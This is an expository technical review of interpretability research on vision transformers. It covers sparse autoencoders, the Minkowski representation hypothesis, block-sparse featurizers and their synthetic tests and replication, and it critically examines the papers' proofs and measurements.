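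*Into the Rabbit Hull* extends the regional account to such combinations. Fel and colleagues started with the linear account and looked for places where it failed. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 atoms on the last layer of DINOv2's base model. About eight atoms are active per token, and together they explain more than 88% of the variance. The model is an archetypal SAE, which requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. They used 128,000 cluster centres to approximate the set of real activations.

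They then trained linear readouts for three tasks and measured each atom's importance by its average contribution to a readout's output. The three tasks relied on largely different atoms. Classification used the most, which is partly to be expected because a readout for 1,000 classes has more outputs.

In classification, Fel and colleagues found that a typical ImageNet class has one important atom that is active on the object and another that is active everywhere except on the object. They call the second kind "Elsewhere" concepts. An ordinary background detector would stay active if the object were removed, but these atoms switch off. The researchers tested this by masking random parts of a picture of a rabbit thousands of times and recording the atom's weight. Hiding the rabbit reduced the weight most, even though the atom was active only on the grass around the rabbit.

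Fel and colleagues read such an atom as a kind of negation, "not the object, but the object exists", and mention distributed evidence as an alternative. The second reading requires fewer assumptions. Self-attention passes information about the rabbit to the other tokens, and since the classifier averages all the patch tokens, evidence stored on the grass counts as much as evidence on the fur. The evidence on the grass would also remain if something covered part of the rabbit. The atom could be inactive on the rabbit itself because atoms for ears and fur take the eight places. On either reading, a heat map of the atom would suggest that the network recognises rabbits by their background, which the masking test shows to be false.

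For segmentation, which assigns a class to every patch, the 50 most important atoms were all active along the outlines of objects. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered pictures in five ways, such as blurring away shadows or warping the perspective, and recorded which atoms changed. The atoms formed three families, which respond to converging lines, to shadows and shading, and to changes in the fineness of texture. Many atoms responded to more than one of these.

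DINOv2 also has four register tokens, which don't correspond to any image patch and which the network can use to store information about the whole image. Hundreds of atoms were active only on these tokens, and they responded to properties such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

### Where independent directions fit badly

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues use a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis that also requires any two atoms to be nearly perpendicular. They report several departures from it.

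Three atoms were weakly active across the entire dataset. They encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture, so position is not sparse. Linear classifiers trained to recover each token's exact grid position were almost perfect up to layer 8 and then failed, at the same point that position shrinks towards a two-dimensional plane. These results fit the linear account except for its premise that few concepts are active at once.

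Some pairs of atoms, such as those for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines, point in almost exactly opposite directions. An SAE with non-negative weights needs two atoms to describe one axis with a positive and a negative end, so we would expect such pairs if some concepts are signed directions, an interpretation that Fel and colleagues accept.

The directions in the dictionary as a whole are also far from evenly spread. In the most even arrangement computed for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, no two directions had a dot product above 0.066. For random directions, the largest would be about 0.22. Many pairs of learned atoms exceeded even that, and training had moved the atoms away from the even arrangement. The 100 most important atoms for each task were especially similar to one another and lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. Joint activity explains little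 of this pattern, because the correlation between how often two atoms were active together and how similar their directions were was only 0.28.

The autoencoder's design may explain more of the crowding. Its atoms have to be averages of real activations, so if the cloud of activations is stretched in some directions or lies off-centre, the atoms will crowd together too. Training an SAE without this constraint on the same tokens would show how much of the crowding the constraint causes.

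The last departure doesn't depend on a dictionary. The patch tokens of a single image stay connected and low-dimensional even without position information, which itself appears only around the third to fifth principal components. Fel and colleagues suggest that tokens interpolate between landmarks. DINOv2's training makes this plausible, because two parts of its objective each describe tokens by graded membership in 128,000 prototypes. But neighbouring patches also tend to look alike and exchange information through attention, which would make their tokens vary smoothly under almost any account of the geometry.

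### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

The landmarks lead to a new hypothesis about the activation space. Call a landmark an archetype, such as a typical rabbit, and collect related archetypes into groups, which Fel and colleagues call tiles. One tile might contain a rabbit, a cat and a fox, and another might contain near, middling and far. The weighted averages of the archetypes in a tile, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, form a convex polytope, such as a triangle for three archetypes. A token is a sum of one such average from each active tile:

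x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each active tile i,

where aᵢⱼ is archetype j of tile i. The Minkowski representation hypothesis holds that the activation space is the Minkowski sum of the tiles' polytopes and that each token uses only a few tiles. The version that Fel and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds a third condition, that archetypes of the same tile tend to be active together. A concept is then an archetype or a region around several archetypes.

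The theoretical case rests on how attention works:

1. An attention head gives every token in the image a weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
2. The head outputs the average of the tokens' value vectors under these weights, so its output lies in the polytope that the value vectors span.
3. A linear map then carries this polytope to another polytope.
4. The layer adds the results from all its heads, so its output lies in a Minkowski sum of polytopes.

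Each step is correct for a single image, but a head computes its value vectors from that image's tokens, so the polytope changes from image to image. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across images, and an image of a lone rabbit presumably produces no value vector for a typical cat. Some mechanism besides attention would have to keep the polytope's corners fixed.

The argument also shows only that outputs lie inside the sum. To show that they fill it, Fel and colleagues assume that a head can produce any set of weights. In DINOv2's base model, a head computes its weights for 261 tokens from a query of 64 numbers, so it can't produce most sets of weights. The outputs might still fill the sum, but the proof doesn't establish that they do.

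Attention does not make the tiles sparse either. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so the head cannot switch off completely, though it can come close by attending to a token whose value vector is near zero.

### The rest of the transformer

The published proofs cover only attention and affine maps (a linear map plus a fixed shift), but a token in the last layer has passed through much more than one attention step.

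A transformer's residual connections add the output of each attention layer to the incoming token, which only adds more terms to the Minkowski sum. This makes the sum long, with 144 polytopes for 12 layers of 12 heads, plus one for the original patch. Each layer's contribution also depends on the incoming token, so some combinations may never occur.

Feed-forward layers can destroy convexity. For example, a layer with two ReLU units can map each number t in the segment from −1 to 1 to the pair (t, |t|). The result is a V with ends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which is not convex because the midpoint between its ends, (0, 1), is not on it. DINOv2 uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, but that function also bends straight lines.

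The output of a feed-forward layer still lies within a Minkowski sum. Each neuron contributes along a single line, up to some limit, so the layer adds a point from a sum of line segments. But a segment is just a direction with a maximum strength, so in this part of the network, the account of concepts as regions reduces to the account of concepts as directions.

Normalisation is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. LayerNorm, the usual form in vision transformers, subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Before a final fixed rescaling, this places every token at almost the same distance from the origin (√768, or about 27.7), so tokens lie on the surface of a sphere and a straight segment becomes an arc. Tokens read after a LayerNorm can lie inside a Minkowski sum of polytopes, but they cannot fill one that has more than one point, because such a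 sum contains straight segments and the surface of a sphere does not.

Fel and colleagues note that the scale factor depends on the token, and that many forms of normalisation become affine after training. Batch normalisation does, because it then uses stored averages, but LayerNorm still computes a new scale for every token. A more promising defence is that LayerNorm turns a convex region into one that is convex along the sphere's arcs. That would preserve Gärdenfors's idea of betweenness but not the simple sum.

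### Three measurements on DINOv2

The theory doesn't settle whether concepts are bounded regions, so the case for this view depends on data. Fel and colleagues offer three results, which they describe as preliminary, from the last layer of DINOv2.

They moved from one token to another in a straight line and found that the path soon left the region where real tokens lie. Paths that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. They take this as support for the hypothesis, but a sum of convex sets is convex, so if tokens filled such a sum, a straight line between two of them would stay inside it. The result fits better with their looser description, in which different images select different tiles and the activation space is a union of many sums. It also fits tokens lying on a sphere, because straight lines between points on a sphere pass through its empty interior. The hopping paths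 could hardly have strayed far, because they were built to pass through real tokens.

Next, they compared the SAE with archetypal analysis, which rebuilds each token as an average of a few archetypes that are themselves averages of real tokens. With about ten archetypes per image, it matched the SAE's accuracy. This is impressive given how tightly the archetypes are constrained, but they are fitted to each image separately, while the SAE uses one dictionary for 1.4 million images. Ten archetypes also lie in a flat space of nine dimensions, and principal component analysis, which finds the best-fitting flat space of that size, would rebuild the tokens at least as accurately. The result is therefore good evidence that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions, but it doesn't show that they are mixtures of landmarks.

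Finally, sorting the archetypes by how often they were active together produced blocks in the table of joint activity, as the hypothesis predicts for tiles. Sorting a table by similarity tends to produce blocks, so this result needs to be compared with the same procedure applied to shuffled weights.

Fel and colleagues present the hypothesis as a refinement of the linear one. They do not claim that their results contradict the linear hypothesis, which would go beyond their evidence.

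### One hexagon, two sets of concepts

Even if the hypothesis were exactly true, the shape of the activation space might not determine the tiles. For example, a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 is the Minkowski sum of three segments of length 1 at 60 degrees to one another. It is also the Minkowski sum of two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, one pointing up and the other down.

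This is because the outline of a sum of flat convex shapes is made up of the edges of its parts, arranged by direction. Each segment contributes two edges, on opposite sides of the hexagon, and each triangle contributes three. The segments and the triangles produce the same six edges.

In a network, the three segments would be three properties that vary independently in strength, as in the linear account but with upper and lower limits. The two triangles would be two properties, each a mixture of three archetypes. A researcher who saw only the hexagon could not tell which description was right, or even whether the network had two concepts or three.

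Fel and colleagues use support functions, which measure how far a set extends in each direction, to prove that a sum of sets can usually be divided into parts in many ways. The proof relies on the fact that the extents of the parts add up to the extent of the sum. Their example is a rectangle, one side of which can be cut at any point into two shorter segments. Some shapes, such as triangles, are less ambiguous. A triangle can only be a sum of smaller copies of itself, so it cannot be a sum of segments.

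The density of points can help show whether a hexagon is a sum of three segments or of two triangles when its outline does not. If the strengths along the three segments are independent and uniform, the density halfway from the centre of the hexagon to its edge is half the density at the centre. If the points come uniformly and independently from the two triangles, the density there is a quarter of the density at the centre. This test requires knowing how the concepts are distributed, and in photographs they are neither uniform nor independent. Fel and colleagues propose recording what each head contributes before the layer adds the contributions together, so that researchers don't have to split the sum.

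### Telling regions from directions

The accounts differ most sharply in the rule that the weights in a tile sum to 1. If a rabbit fades into fog over a series of pictures, the weight of a "rabbit" direction can fall to zero while nothing replaces it, whereas the share of a "rabbit" archetype must pass to other archetypes of the same tile, or the whole tile must drop out. An experimenter could look for this trade-off with an autoencoder that neither imposes the rule nor fixes the number of active atoms, since a fixed number would create a trade-off of its own.

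The accounts also differ about what happens beyond the typical example. Fel and colleagues predict that pushing an activation towards an archetype strengthens the concept until the activation reaches it, and that pushing further weakens the concept. A plateau alone would not show which account is right, because any vector added in ever larger amounts eventually outweighs the rest of the token, and the result after LayerNorm then barely changes. A test would support the regional account only if the effect peaked at an archetype that researchers had located beforehand.

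If heads create the tiles, archetypes found in the final tokens should match the recorded outputs of particular heads across many images. A transformer with random weights is a necessary control because its heads also form averages. Polytopes that appear without training come from the architecture and don't show what the network has learned. Archetypes found on some images could also be used to reconstruct the tokens of others, with and without requiring the mixture weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. If this requirement barely reduces accuracy, the mixtures are probably real.

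Convexity is a strong claim that can be tested, because a convex region cannot have a hole. If hue forms a circle in activation space, with red opposite cyan, convexity implies that the midpoint between them is also an ordinary member of the colour region, perhaps grey. If later layers respond erratically to such midpoints, the concept is only the circle and does not include the disc inside it.

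## Concepts as small subspaces with coordinates inside

The Minkowski representation hypothesis lets several concepts add up in one patch token while each keeps its own positions, but the researchers tested it with archetypes fitted to one image at a time. A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) also combines sums with positions, but it doesn't require concepts to be convex, and it learns a single dictionary for all images. Each dictionary entry is a block, a small subspace with b directions, whereas each entry in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has only one direction. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun give the example of trees, which can be saplings or redwoods, green or bare. An SAE's direction for trees can measure how strongly a patch shows a tree, while a block also has coordinates for the kind of tree.

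### A sum of points on manifolds

Fel and colleagues start from the sum x = Σ mᵢ, in which each active concept contributes one point on its own manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this model the additive mixture of manifolds.

Splitting x into its parts means finding which manifolds are active and where on each one the activation lies. Fel and colleagues argue that a featurizer should treat these two tasks differently. Few concepts are active at once, so a penalty should discourage adding another. But a point at 45 degrees on a circle is as likely as a point at 0 degrees, so there is no reason to discourage using both coordinates of the circle's plane. An ordinary SAE penalizes every active atom, whether the atom adds a new concept or a second coordinate for the same one.

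They also assume that each manifold lies in a linear subspace of b dimensions, where b is much smaller than the number of dimensions of the activation space. For each subspace g, they take b perpendicular vectors of length 1 as the rows of a matrix D_g, called a frame. The contribution of concept g is then z_g D_g, where z_g is a list of b coordinates, and the whole activation is

x = Σ z_g D_g + ε,

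with ε standing for Gaussian noise. The code z contains the coordinates for all G blocks, most of them zero.

A linear subspace has to pass through the origin, so it can need an extra dimension to contain a shape that is offset from the origin. A circle centred on the origin needs b = 2. But if all its points also share a constant contribution perpendicular to the circle's plane, the smallest linear subspace that contains them has three dimensions. A concept like "ear" seems likely to have such a constant, since all ears presumably contribute something in common.

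### From a prior to a penalty

Fel and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior to derive what the featurizer should minimise. This standard statistical assumption says that a quantity is either exactly zero (the spike) or follows a broad distribution (the slab). Each block is active with probability p, independently of the others. If a block is inactive, z_g = 0; if it is active, z_g is drawn uniformly from a b-dimensional ball of radius R.

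With the dictionary fixed, they look for the code z that is most probable given x:

1. The noise has variance σ² in every direction, so the negative log-likelihood of a code is ‖x − zD‖²/(2σ²), plus a constant.
2. Each inactive block adds −log(1 − p) to the negative log-prior.
3. The uniform density inside the ball is 1/V, where V is the ball's volume, so each active block adds −log p + log V.
4. An active block therefore costs log[V(1 − p)/p] more than an inactive one, wherever in the ball its position lies.
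5. Adding the terms and multiplying by σ² gives the objective

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[V(1 − p)/p].

The code must also keep every block inside its ball, because the prior gives zero probability to anything outside it. The proof includes this condition, but the paper's main statement of the result leaves it out.

Block sparsity means that the penalty counts active blocks, regardless of how many coordinates each one uses. According to Fel and colleagues, SAEs tile curved concepts as a predictable result of penalizing each atom instead.

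The form of this penalty is better justified than its size, which depends on the units used to measure the code. The most probable set of concepts shouldn't depend on that choice. The problem arises because step 4 compares a probability, which has no units, with a probability density, which does. Suppose that b = 3, p = 0.01 and R = 1. The ball's volume is then 4.19 and the logarithm is 6.0. If we measure the same activations in units a tenth as large, R becomes 10 and the logarithm rises to 12.9. In units ten times as large, R is 0.1 and the logarithm is −0.9, so the penalty becomes a reward for activating blocks.

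The problem disappears if one compares the total probability that a block is active, summed over all its possible positions, with the probability that it is inactive. For a block that is perpendicular to the other active blocks, and for points well inside the ball, this replaces V by V/(2πσ²)^(b/2), where π is now the usual constant. This is the ratio of the ball's volume to the volume that the noise covers, so it has no units. With R = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the example, the logarithm becomes 10.2, and the block should be active if its length exceeds about 0.45. Each active block still adds a fixed penalty.

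Fel and colleagues add that λ grows with b, so a concept gets extra dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction. With the corrected formula, this holds as long as R is large compared with the noise, but with the original formula it also depends on the units. λ matters little in practice, because two of the three featurizers fix the number of active blocks and the third adjusts its sparsity to a target.

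The derivation also uses only the flat span of each manifold, not its curvature, so a circle, a filled disc and a figure of eight in the same plane all lead to the same penalty. The prior spreads positions evenly through a ball, but the points of a circle lie only on the rim of a disc. A prior for circles would give more weight to points near the rim, and a featurizer based on it could treat a point in the middle as noise. The argument therefore supports block sparsity for concepts that occupy small subspaces, whatever their shape. This is a weaker claim than the paper's, which describes block sparsity as the prior matched to a sum of manifolds.

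Fel and colleagues point out that the exact form of the slab matters less. A Gaussian slab produces the same count of active blocks plus a penalty on their squared lengths. A slab that depends only on length and decays exponentially gives a penalty on the sum of the blocks' lengths.

### Why only the length of a block may count

The frame of a subspace is arbitrary. Rotating the frame's b vectors within the subspace and changing the coordinates to compensate leaves the contribution z_g D_g the same. In a plane, for example, the point with coordinates (3, 4) in one frame has coordinates (5, 0) in another. The sum of the absolute coordinates changes from 7 to 5, and the number of nonzero coordinates from 2 to 1, so a penalty on either would depend on the choice of frame. A penalty on the length would not, because the length is 5 in both frames.

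A rotation can move any point to any other point at the same distance from the origin. So a rule that uses only the coordinates z_g and gives the same result in every frame can depend only on their length, ‖z_g‖.

This conclusion applies only to rules that don't use the frame. A rule that also used D_g could compute the contribution and check whether it lies on a particular curve, and its answer would also be the same in every frame. Selecting blocks by length is therefore sensible when the shape of a concept is unknown, but symmetry alone doesn't rule out other rules.

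For the same reason, a featurizer can't use the ReLU step found in most SAEs, which sets negative coordinates to zero. With a ReLU, a two-dimensional block with perpendicular directions could represent only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin, and a three-dimensional block only an eighth of a sphere. The choice of frame would determine which part it could represent. Fel and colleagues found that removing the ReLU mattered for all the versions they built.

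### Three ways to build the featurizer

Minimizing the objective exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in general. Fel and colleagues therefore offer three approximations. Each computes the coordinates of all the blocks in one linear step, selects blocks by their length, and reconstructs the activation as x̂ = zD.

| Variant | Encoder | Selection | Constraint on the dictionary | Loss |
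|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | z = xW + c, with W and c learned freely | Keep the k longest blocks | The squared entries of each block sum to at most 1 | Reconstruction error |
| Grassmannian | z_g = γxD_gᵀ, using the decoder's own directions | Keep the k longest blocks | The b directions of each block are perpendicular and have length 1 | Reconstruction error |
| Group lasso | z = xW + c, with W and c learned freely | Shorten block g by θ_g and remove it if it is shorter than θ_g | None listed | Reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the blocks' lengths |

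Suppose three two-dimensional blocks have the coordinates (3, 4), (1, −2) and (0.5, 0), with lengths 5, 2.2 and 0.5. With k = 2, the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers keep (3, 4) and (1, −2) unchanged and set (0.5, 0) to zero. With a threshold of 1, the group lasso featurizer reduces the lengths to 4, 1.2 and 0. The point (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has the same angle. Reducing each coordinate by 1 would have given (2, 3) and changed the angle by about three degrees.

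With b = 1, the vanilla version is a TopK SAE that allows negative weights. Its encoder starts as a rescaled copy of the transposed decoder, which prevents most blocks from becoming permanently inactive.

The Grassmannian version is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all b-dimensional subspaces of a space. It learns only its dictionary and one number, γ, which corrects the overall scale of the code. Only directions within the same block have to be perpendicular, so different blocks can overlap. Training gradually shifts the directions within a block away from perpendicular, and restoring them every 20 steps was enough.

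Yuan and Lin introduced the group lasso in 2006 to select whole groups of variables in a regression. Its penalty on the sum of lengths is easier to minimise than a count of active blocks, but it makes the recovered contributions too short, as the usual penalty does in an SAE. Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while the number of active blocks exceeds a target. Without a limit on the atoms' lengths, training could also lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

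On real activations, all three variants can use an auxiliary loss that trains the k longest unselected blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks did not. This gives blocks a training signal even when they aren't selected.

The argument from rotations fits the Grassmannian version best, because there a code has the same length as its contribution. In the other two versions, the atoms of a block can differ in length and need not be perpendicular. For example, if a block has perpendicular atoms of lengths 0.9 and 0.1, the code (1, 0) contributes a vector of length 0.9 and the code (0, 5) a vector of length 0.5. Selection by code length still ranks (0, 5) far higher.

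Fel and colleagues consider the principle of block sparsity more important than any one implementation, and they don't expect it to suit every kind of model. They mention that robotics models whose activations follow a path through time may need a different kind of featurizer.

### How to read a block

For each patch, a block's length, ‖z_g‖, is meant to measure how strongly the concept is present, and its position is meant to show which variety of the concept the patch contains. Independent subspace analysis already used length to measure strength. One can show the length as a single-colour heat map, as for an SAE's atom.

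The learned coordinates are a poor guide to position because their axes are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues collect the contributions z_g D_g from all the patches where the block is active and apply principal component analysis (PCA). This gives new axes within the subspace, ordered by how much the contributions vary along them. They then show each patch's first three coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar colours have similar positions within the block. In one block of DINOv3, the colour changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top, whether the arch belongs to a viaduct or a church.

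PCA does not always remove the arbitrariness in the choice of axes. If the contributions are evenly spread around a circle, they vary equally in every direction of its plane, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane fit equally well. Two training runs could then colour the same concept differently. The arrangement of the points could still be compared between runs, but the individual axes would have no meaning.

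Length is also an imperfect measure of presence. If a concept's contributions form a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 0), their lengths range from 1 to 3 even though the concept is fully present at every point. A heat map of these lengths would show some varieties as three times as strong as others. Length reliably measures strength only if all varieties of a concept lie at the same distance from the origin when equally present, and a stronger presence moves them outwards. Otherwise, one has to look at length and position together.

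### A test with known answers

Since nobody knows the true concepts of an image network, Fel and colleagues first tested the featurizers on synthetic data. They built 128 factors, each a shape in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight segments, and half were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets) and helices. They centred every shape on the origin, scaled it to the same average size and gave it a random orientation. To make each data point, they chose four factors at random, picked a random point from each and added the four points together, without noise.

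The spans of the 128 factors add up to 237 dimensions, nearly twice as many as the space has, so their subspaces must overlap. This makes the task harder than the earlier benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues, in which all the shapes could have fit without overlapping.

The researchers trained the featurizers on 300,000 points and scored them on 100,000 others. For each factor, they picked the block whose activity best predicted whether the factor was present, then measured how much of the variance in the factor's true contribution that block alone could reconstruct. For the SAE, they used the best-fitting atoms instead of a block, with one atom for each dimension of the factor's span. They also modified two competing featurizers, SMixAE and the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), to bring them closer to block sparsity.

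| Featurizer | Variance recovered per factor | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Ceiling | 0.99 | – |

The ceiling comes from a procedure that knows the true subspaces and which of them are active, and solves for all the contributions together.

Interference probably explains much of the gap between the BSFs and this ceiling. The Grassmannian encoder finds a block's coordinates by projecting the whole activation onto the block's subspace, so it also picks up parts of the three other active factors. On average, a vector with a random direction in 128 dimensions has b/128 of its squared length in a given b-dimensional subspace. With b = 3, the three other factors together add error equal to 9/128, or about 7%, of the factor's own variance. Recovery would then be about 0.93 even if every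 subspace were exact. A freely learned encoder can avoid some of this interference.

Half of the factors are straight segments, which suit an SAE that allows negative weights. The SAE's average score of 0.53 therefore probably combines better scores on segments with worse ones on curved shapes. The recovered shapes shown by Fel and colleagues support this, since the SAE reduces curved factors to scattered slivers.

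The test data fit the model underlying BSFs, since they are sums of a few independent contributions, each in a subspace of at most three dimensions. The test shows that BSFs can recover this structure where it exists, which was not guaranteed because training could have split or mixed the factors. It is not evidence that DINOv3 has this structure.

The researchers also reported each featurizer's results at its best setting. For the vanilla version, this was b = 4 and k = 4, the true number of active factors, which is unknown for a real network.

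The scores are weak evidence about whether length measures presence. Because the segments pass through the origin, a factor can be active and contribute almost nothing. If positions on a segment are uniform and their root-mean-square length is 1, about 12% of them have a length below 0.2. A featurizer that misses these points loses very little variance, so it can score well while often reporting an active factor as absent.

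### Choosing one concept or adding several

The low score of the MFA has a simple geometric cause. The method dates from the 1990s, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. An MFA divides activation space into regions. Region c has a centre μ_c and a few directions, the columns of a matrix W_c, along which activations vary around the centre. The model assumes that each activation comes from a single region:

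x = μ_c + W_c z + noise.

Given an activation, the MFA computes the probability that each region produced it. These probabilities, called responsibilities, sum to 1. The MFA then reconstructs the activation as an average of the regions' predictions, weighted by their responsibilities.

An MFA thus has multi-dimensional units like those of a BSF, but it models each activation as coming from one unit, while a BSF models it as a sum of units. If the responsibilities for fur and shadow are each one half, the activation is equally likely to have come from either unit under the MFA, which cannot represent that both contributed.

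When four perpendicular factors are active, each with a contribution of length 1, the best average gives each a weight of one quarter, so each contribution comes out at a quarter of its true length. The error is three quarters of the length, and the variance recovered is 1 − 0.75², or 0.44. Fel and colleagues measured 0.38 per factor and about 0.47 for the activation as a whole, which is close to this estimate. An MFA could also represent sums by using a separate region for every combination, but it would need about 10.7 million regions to cover every choice of four factors from 128.

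The repair keeps the subspaces the MFA learned but adds their contributions. For each activation, it selects the k subspaces that fit best and solves for all their coordinates together. Brief further training can follow. Recovery rises to 0.88, so the MFA had learned many of the right subspaces but was combining them wrongly. Fel and colleagues call this fix a heuristic because it abandons the assumption behind the MFA. Solving for the coordinates together also takes more computation than the single linear step a BSF uses.

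The MFA can still be useful on real networks despite its poor score on synthetic sums. Shafran and colleagues trained it on activations from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using up to 32,000 regions with ten directions each. Some regions covered a single word, such as "in", and others a broad theme, such as films or emotions. In most settings, moving an activation towards the centre of a region steered the model better than changing an SAE feature, typically scoring about twice as high on a combined measure of the text's coherence and how well it expressed the intended concept. Steering towards one theme may not require a method that separates everything else in the activation.

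SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026, also for language models, fails for different reasons. It passes an activation through a group of small encoders, or experts, that each compress it to a few numbers, and then keeps the experts with the longest output vectors. According to Fel and colleagues, this design departs from block sparsity in two ways. First, a leaky ReLU before the compression shrinks negative values, which distorts shapes that extend to both sides of the origin. Second, SMixAE selects experts across a whole batch of activations, so some activations receive more experts than others.

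Removing the leaky ReLU and selecting a fixed number of experts for each activation raised recovery from 0.71 to 0.85. The second change suits this test well because every data point contains exactly four factors. Real patches presumably vary in how many concepts they show, so selecting experts across a batch might be an advantage there. Testing the two changes separately would show how much of the gain comes from removing the leaky ReLU.

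The idea of a multi-dimensional concept is older than these featurizers. Fel and colleagues believe that Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, were the first in interpretability to take it seriously. MCD clusters a network's feature vectors and uses the top principal directions of each cluster as the basis of a concept's subspace. It can then compare a new feature vector with every concept's basis and measure how much each concept matters for the network's prediction.

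Fel and colleagues object that MCD assigns each token to a single subspace instead of a sum of several. This is a fair criticism of the clustering step, which has to put a patch of brown fur in shadow into one cluster, perhaps with other shadows or with other fur. It applies less well to the later step, which decomposes a feature vector among all the concepts. But the subspaces may already be wrong by then, because a cluster of shaded fur gives directions that mix fur and shadow.

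The same difficulty affects sparse subspace clustering, a standard method for finding subspaces in data. The method reconstructs each data point from a few others, assuming they come from the same subspace, and then groups points that help to reconstruct one another. Bhalla and colleagues explain that a point that sums contributions from several subspaces has no single subspace to share with its neighbours. Under the additive model, the clustering therefore has to group dictionary elements instead of data points.

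### An independent repeat of the test

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) of Columbia University repeated the synthetic test with the Grassmannian version. Their data closely resembled the original, with 128 factors in 128 dimensions and four active at a time. They trained a BSF with 256 three-dimensional blocks and an SAE with the same number of parameters. They added a second dataset in which some factors tended to occur together, and tried two methods of grouping the SAE's atoms after training.

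| Method | Independent factors | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, individual atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The results confirm that a BSF does better than an SAE on this kind of data. The BSF's score also didn't change when concepts were correlated, an advantage the original test could not reveal. Grouping atoms after training is less reliable in that case because it depends on which atoms are active together.

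But a score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93–0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. Much of the loss came from factors that had split across blocks, almost always exactly two. The studies may differ in training time and in the range of settings tried, and neither explains the gap.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs from different random starting points. Segments, spheres, helices and tori each nearly always ended up in a single block, but other shapes were split across blocks in some runs. Every factor ended up in a single block in at least one run, so none was impossible to recover.

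This splitting differs from tiling in an SAE, where atoms cover different stretches of the same curve. The two blocks usually represented perpendicular parts of the whole factor, so a helix might have some of its dimensions in one block and the rest in the other. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks began to respond to the factor at about the same time. The blocks' subspaces first grew more alike and then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. The researchers guess that once each block captures variation the other misses, nothing in training pushes them to merge, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

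Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, even when there were exactly as many blocks as factors. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and at k = 8, twice the true number of active factors, every factor split. This is a serious concern for real networks, where the number of active factors is unknown and probably differs from patch to patch. In brief experiments on DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were spread over several blocks.

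Tournament Top-K is a different selection rule, designed to reduce splitting. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps substantially with one it has already accepted. If the overlap between two blocks later becomes large, the block that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, this rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. In a real network, it might suppress one of two different concepts if their subspaces are similar.

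Blocks can also merge factors. Some three-dimensional blocks contained up to three unrelated segments, and the recovery score barely penalises this. If the factors are independent, then when one of three merged segments is active, each of the other two has only a 3 in 127 chance of being active too. Together they add an average error of about 5%, so the block could still score about 0.95 on all three. A high score in either study therefore doesn't rule out some blocks that contain several concepts. In a real network, such a block would look like one concept with three dimensions.

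Jerpelea and Ananthram tried four selection rules on dictionaries that mixed one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, and all four failed. Mixing sizes should help, since a one-dimensional block cannot hold three segments. Under the ordinary rule, however, larger blocks tended to be longer and were selected too often. Dividing each block's length by the square root of its dimension favoured the smallest blocks instead. The researchers calculated that a correct assignment of factors to blocks would have given a lower loss than blocks of equal size. Training didn't reach that assignment because a factor that settled early in a block of the wrong size could not move without raising the loss for a long time. For now, anyone who trains a BSF has to use the same block size b for every concept.

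## How many dimensions a visual concept takes up

In a real network, nobody can check a featurizer's block size b against known concepts. Instead, Fel and colleagues looked for the block size that let them describe DINOv3's activations in the fewest bits, and they measured how much of each block its contents fill. Both methods gave about three dimensions, although the second result depends heavily on the statistic used.

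Reconstruction error can't show how many dimensions a concept takes up. A three-dimensional block can reconstruct anything a two-dimensional one can by leaving its third direction unused, so extra dimensions can only help. In the experiments, accuracy improved with every increase in the block size b, the number of blocks G and the number of active blocks k. Blocks had the largest advantage over single directions in small dictionaries, because a large dictionary can cover a concept with several small blocks. Judged by accuracy alone, the best featurizer would be one block of 768 dimensions, which would reconstruct everything without identifying any individual concept.

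### How accurate a description has to be

To find out how much accuracy matters, Fel and colleagues damaged DINOv3's activations on purpose. They rounded every entry to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, for 13 values of Δ from 0 to 7, and passed the result to linear readouts that they had trained on undamaged activations. The readouts performed three tasks: classifying ImageNet pictures, segmenting ADE20K scenes, and estimating depth in the NYUv2 collection. The researchers measured the damage by

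R² = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²,

summed over all tokens, where x̂ is the rounded activation and x̄ the average activation. Classification and segmentation hardly suffered until R² fell below about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

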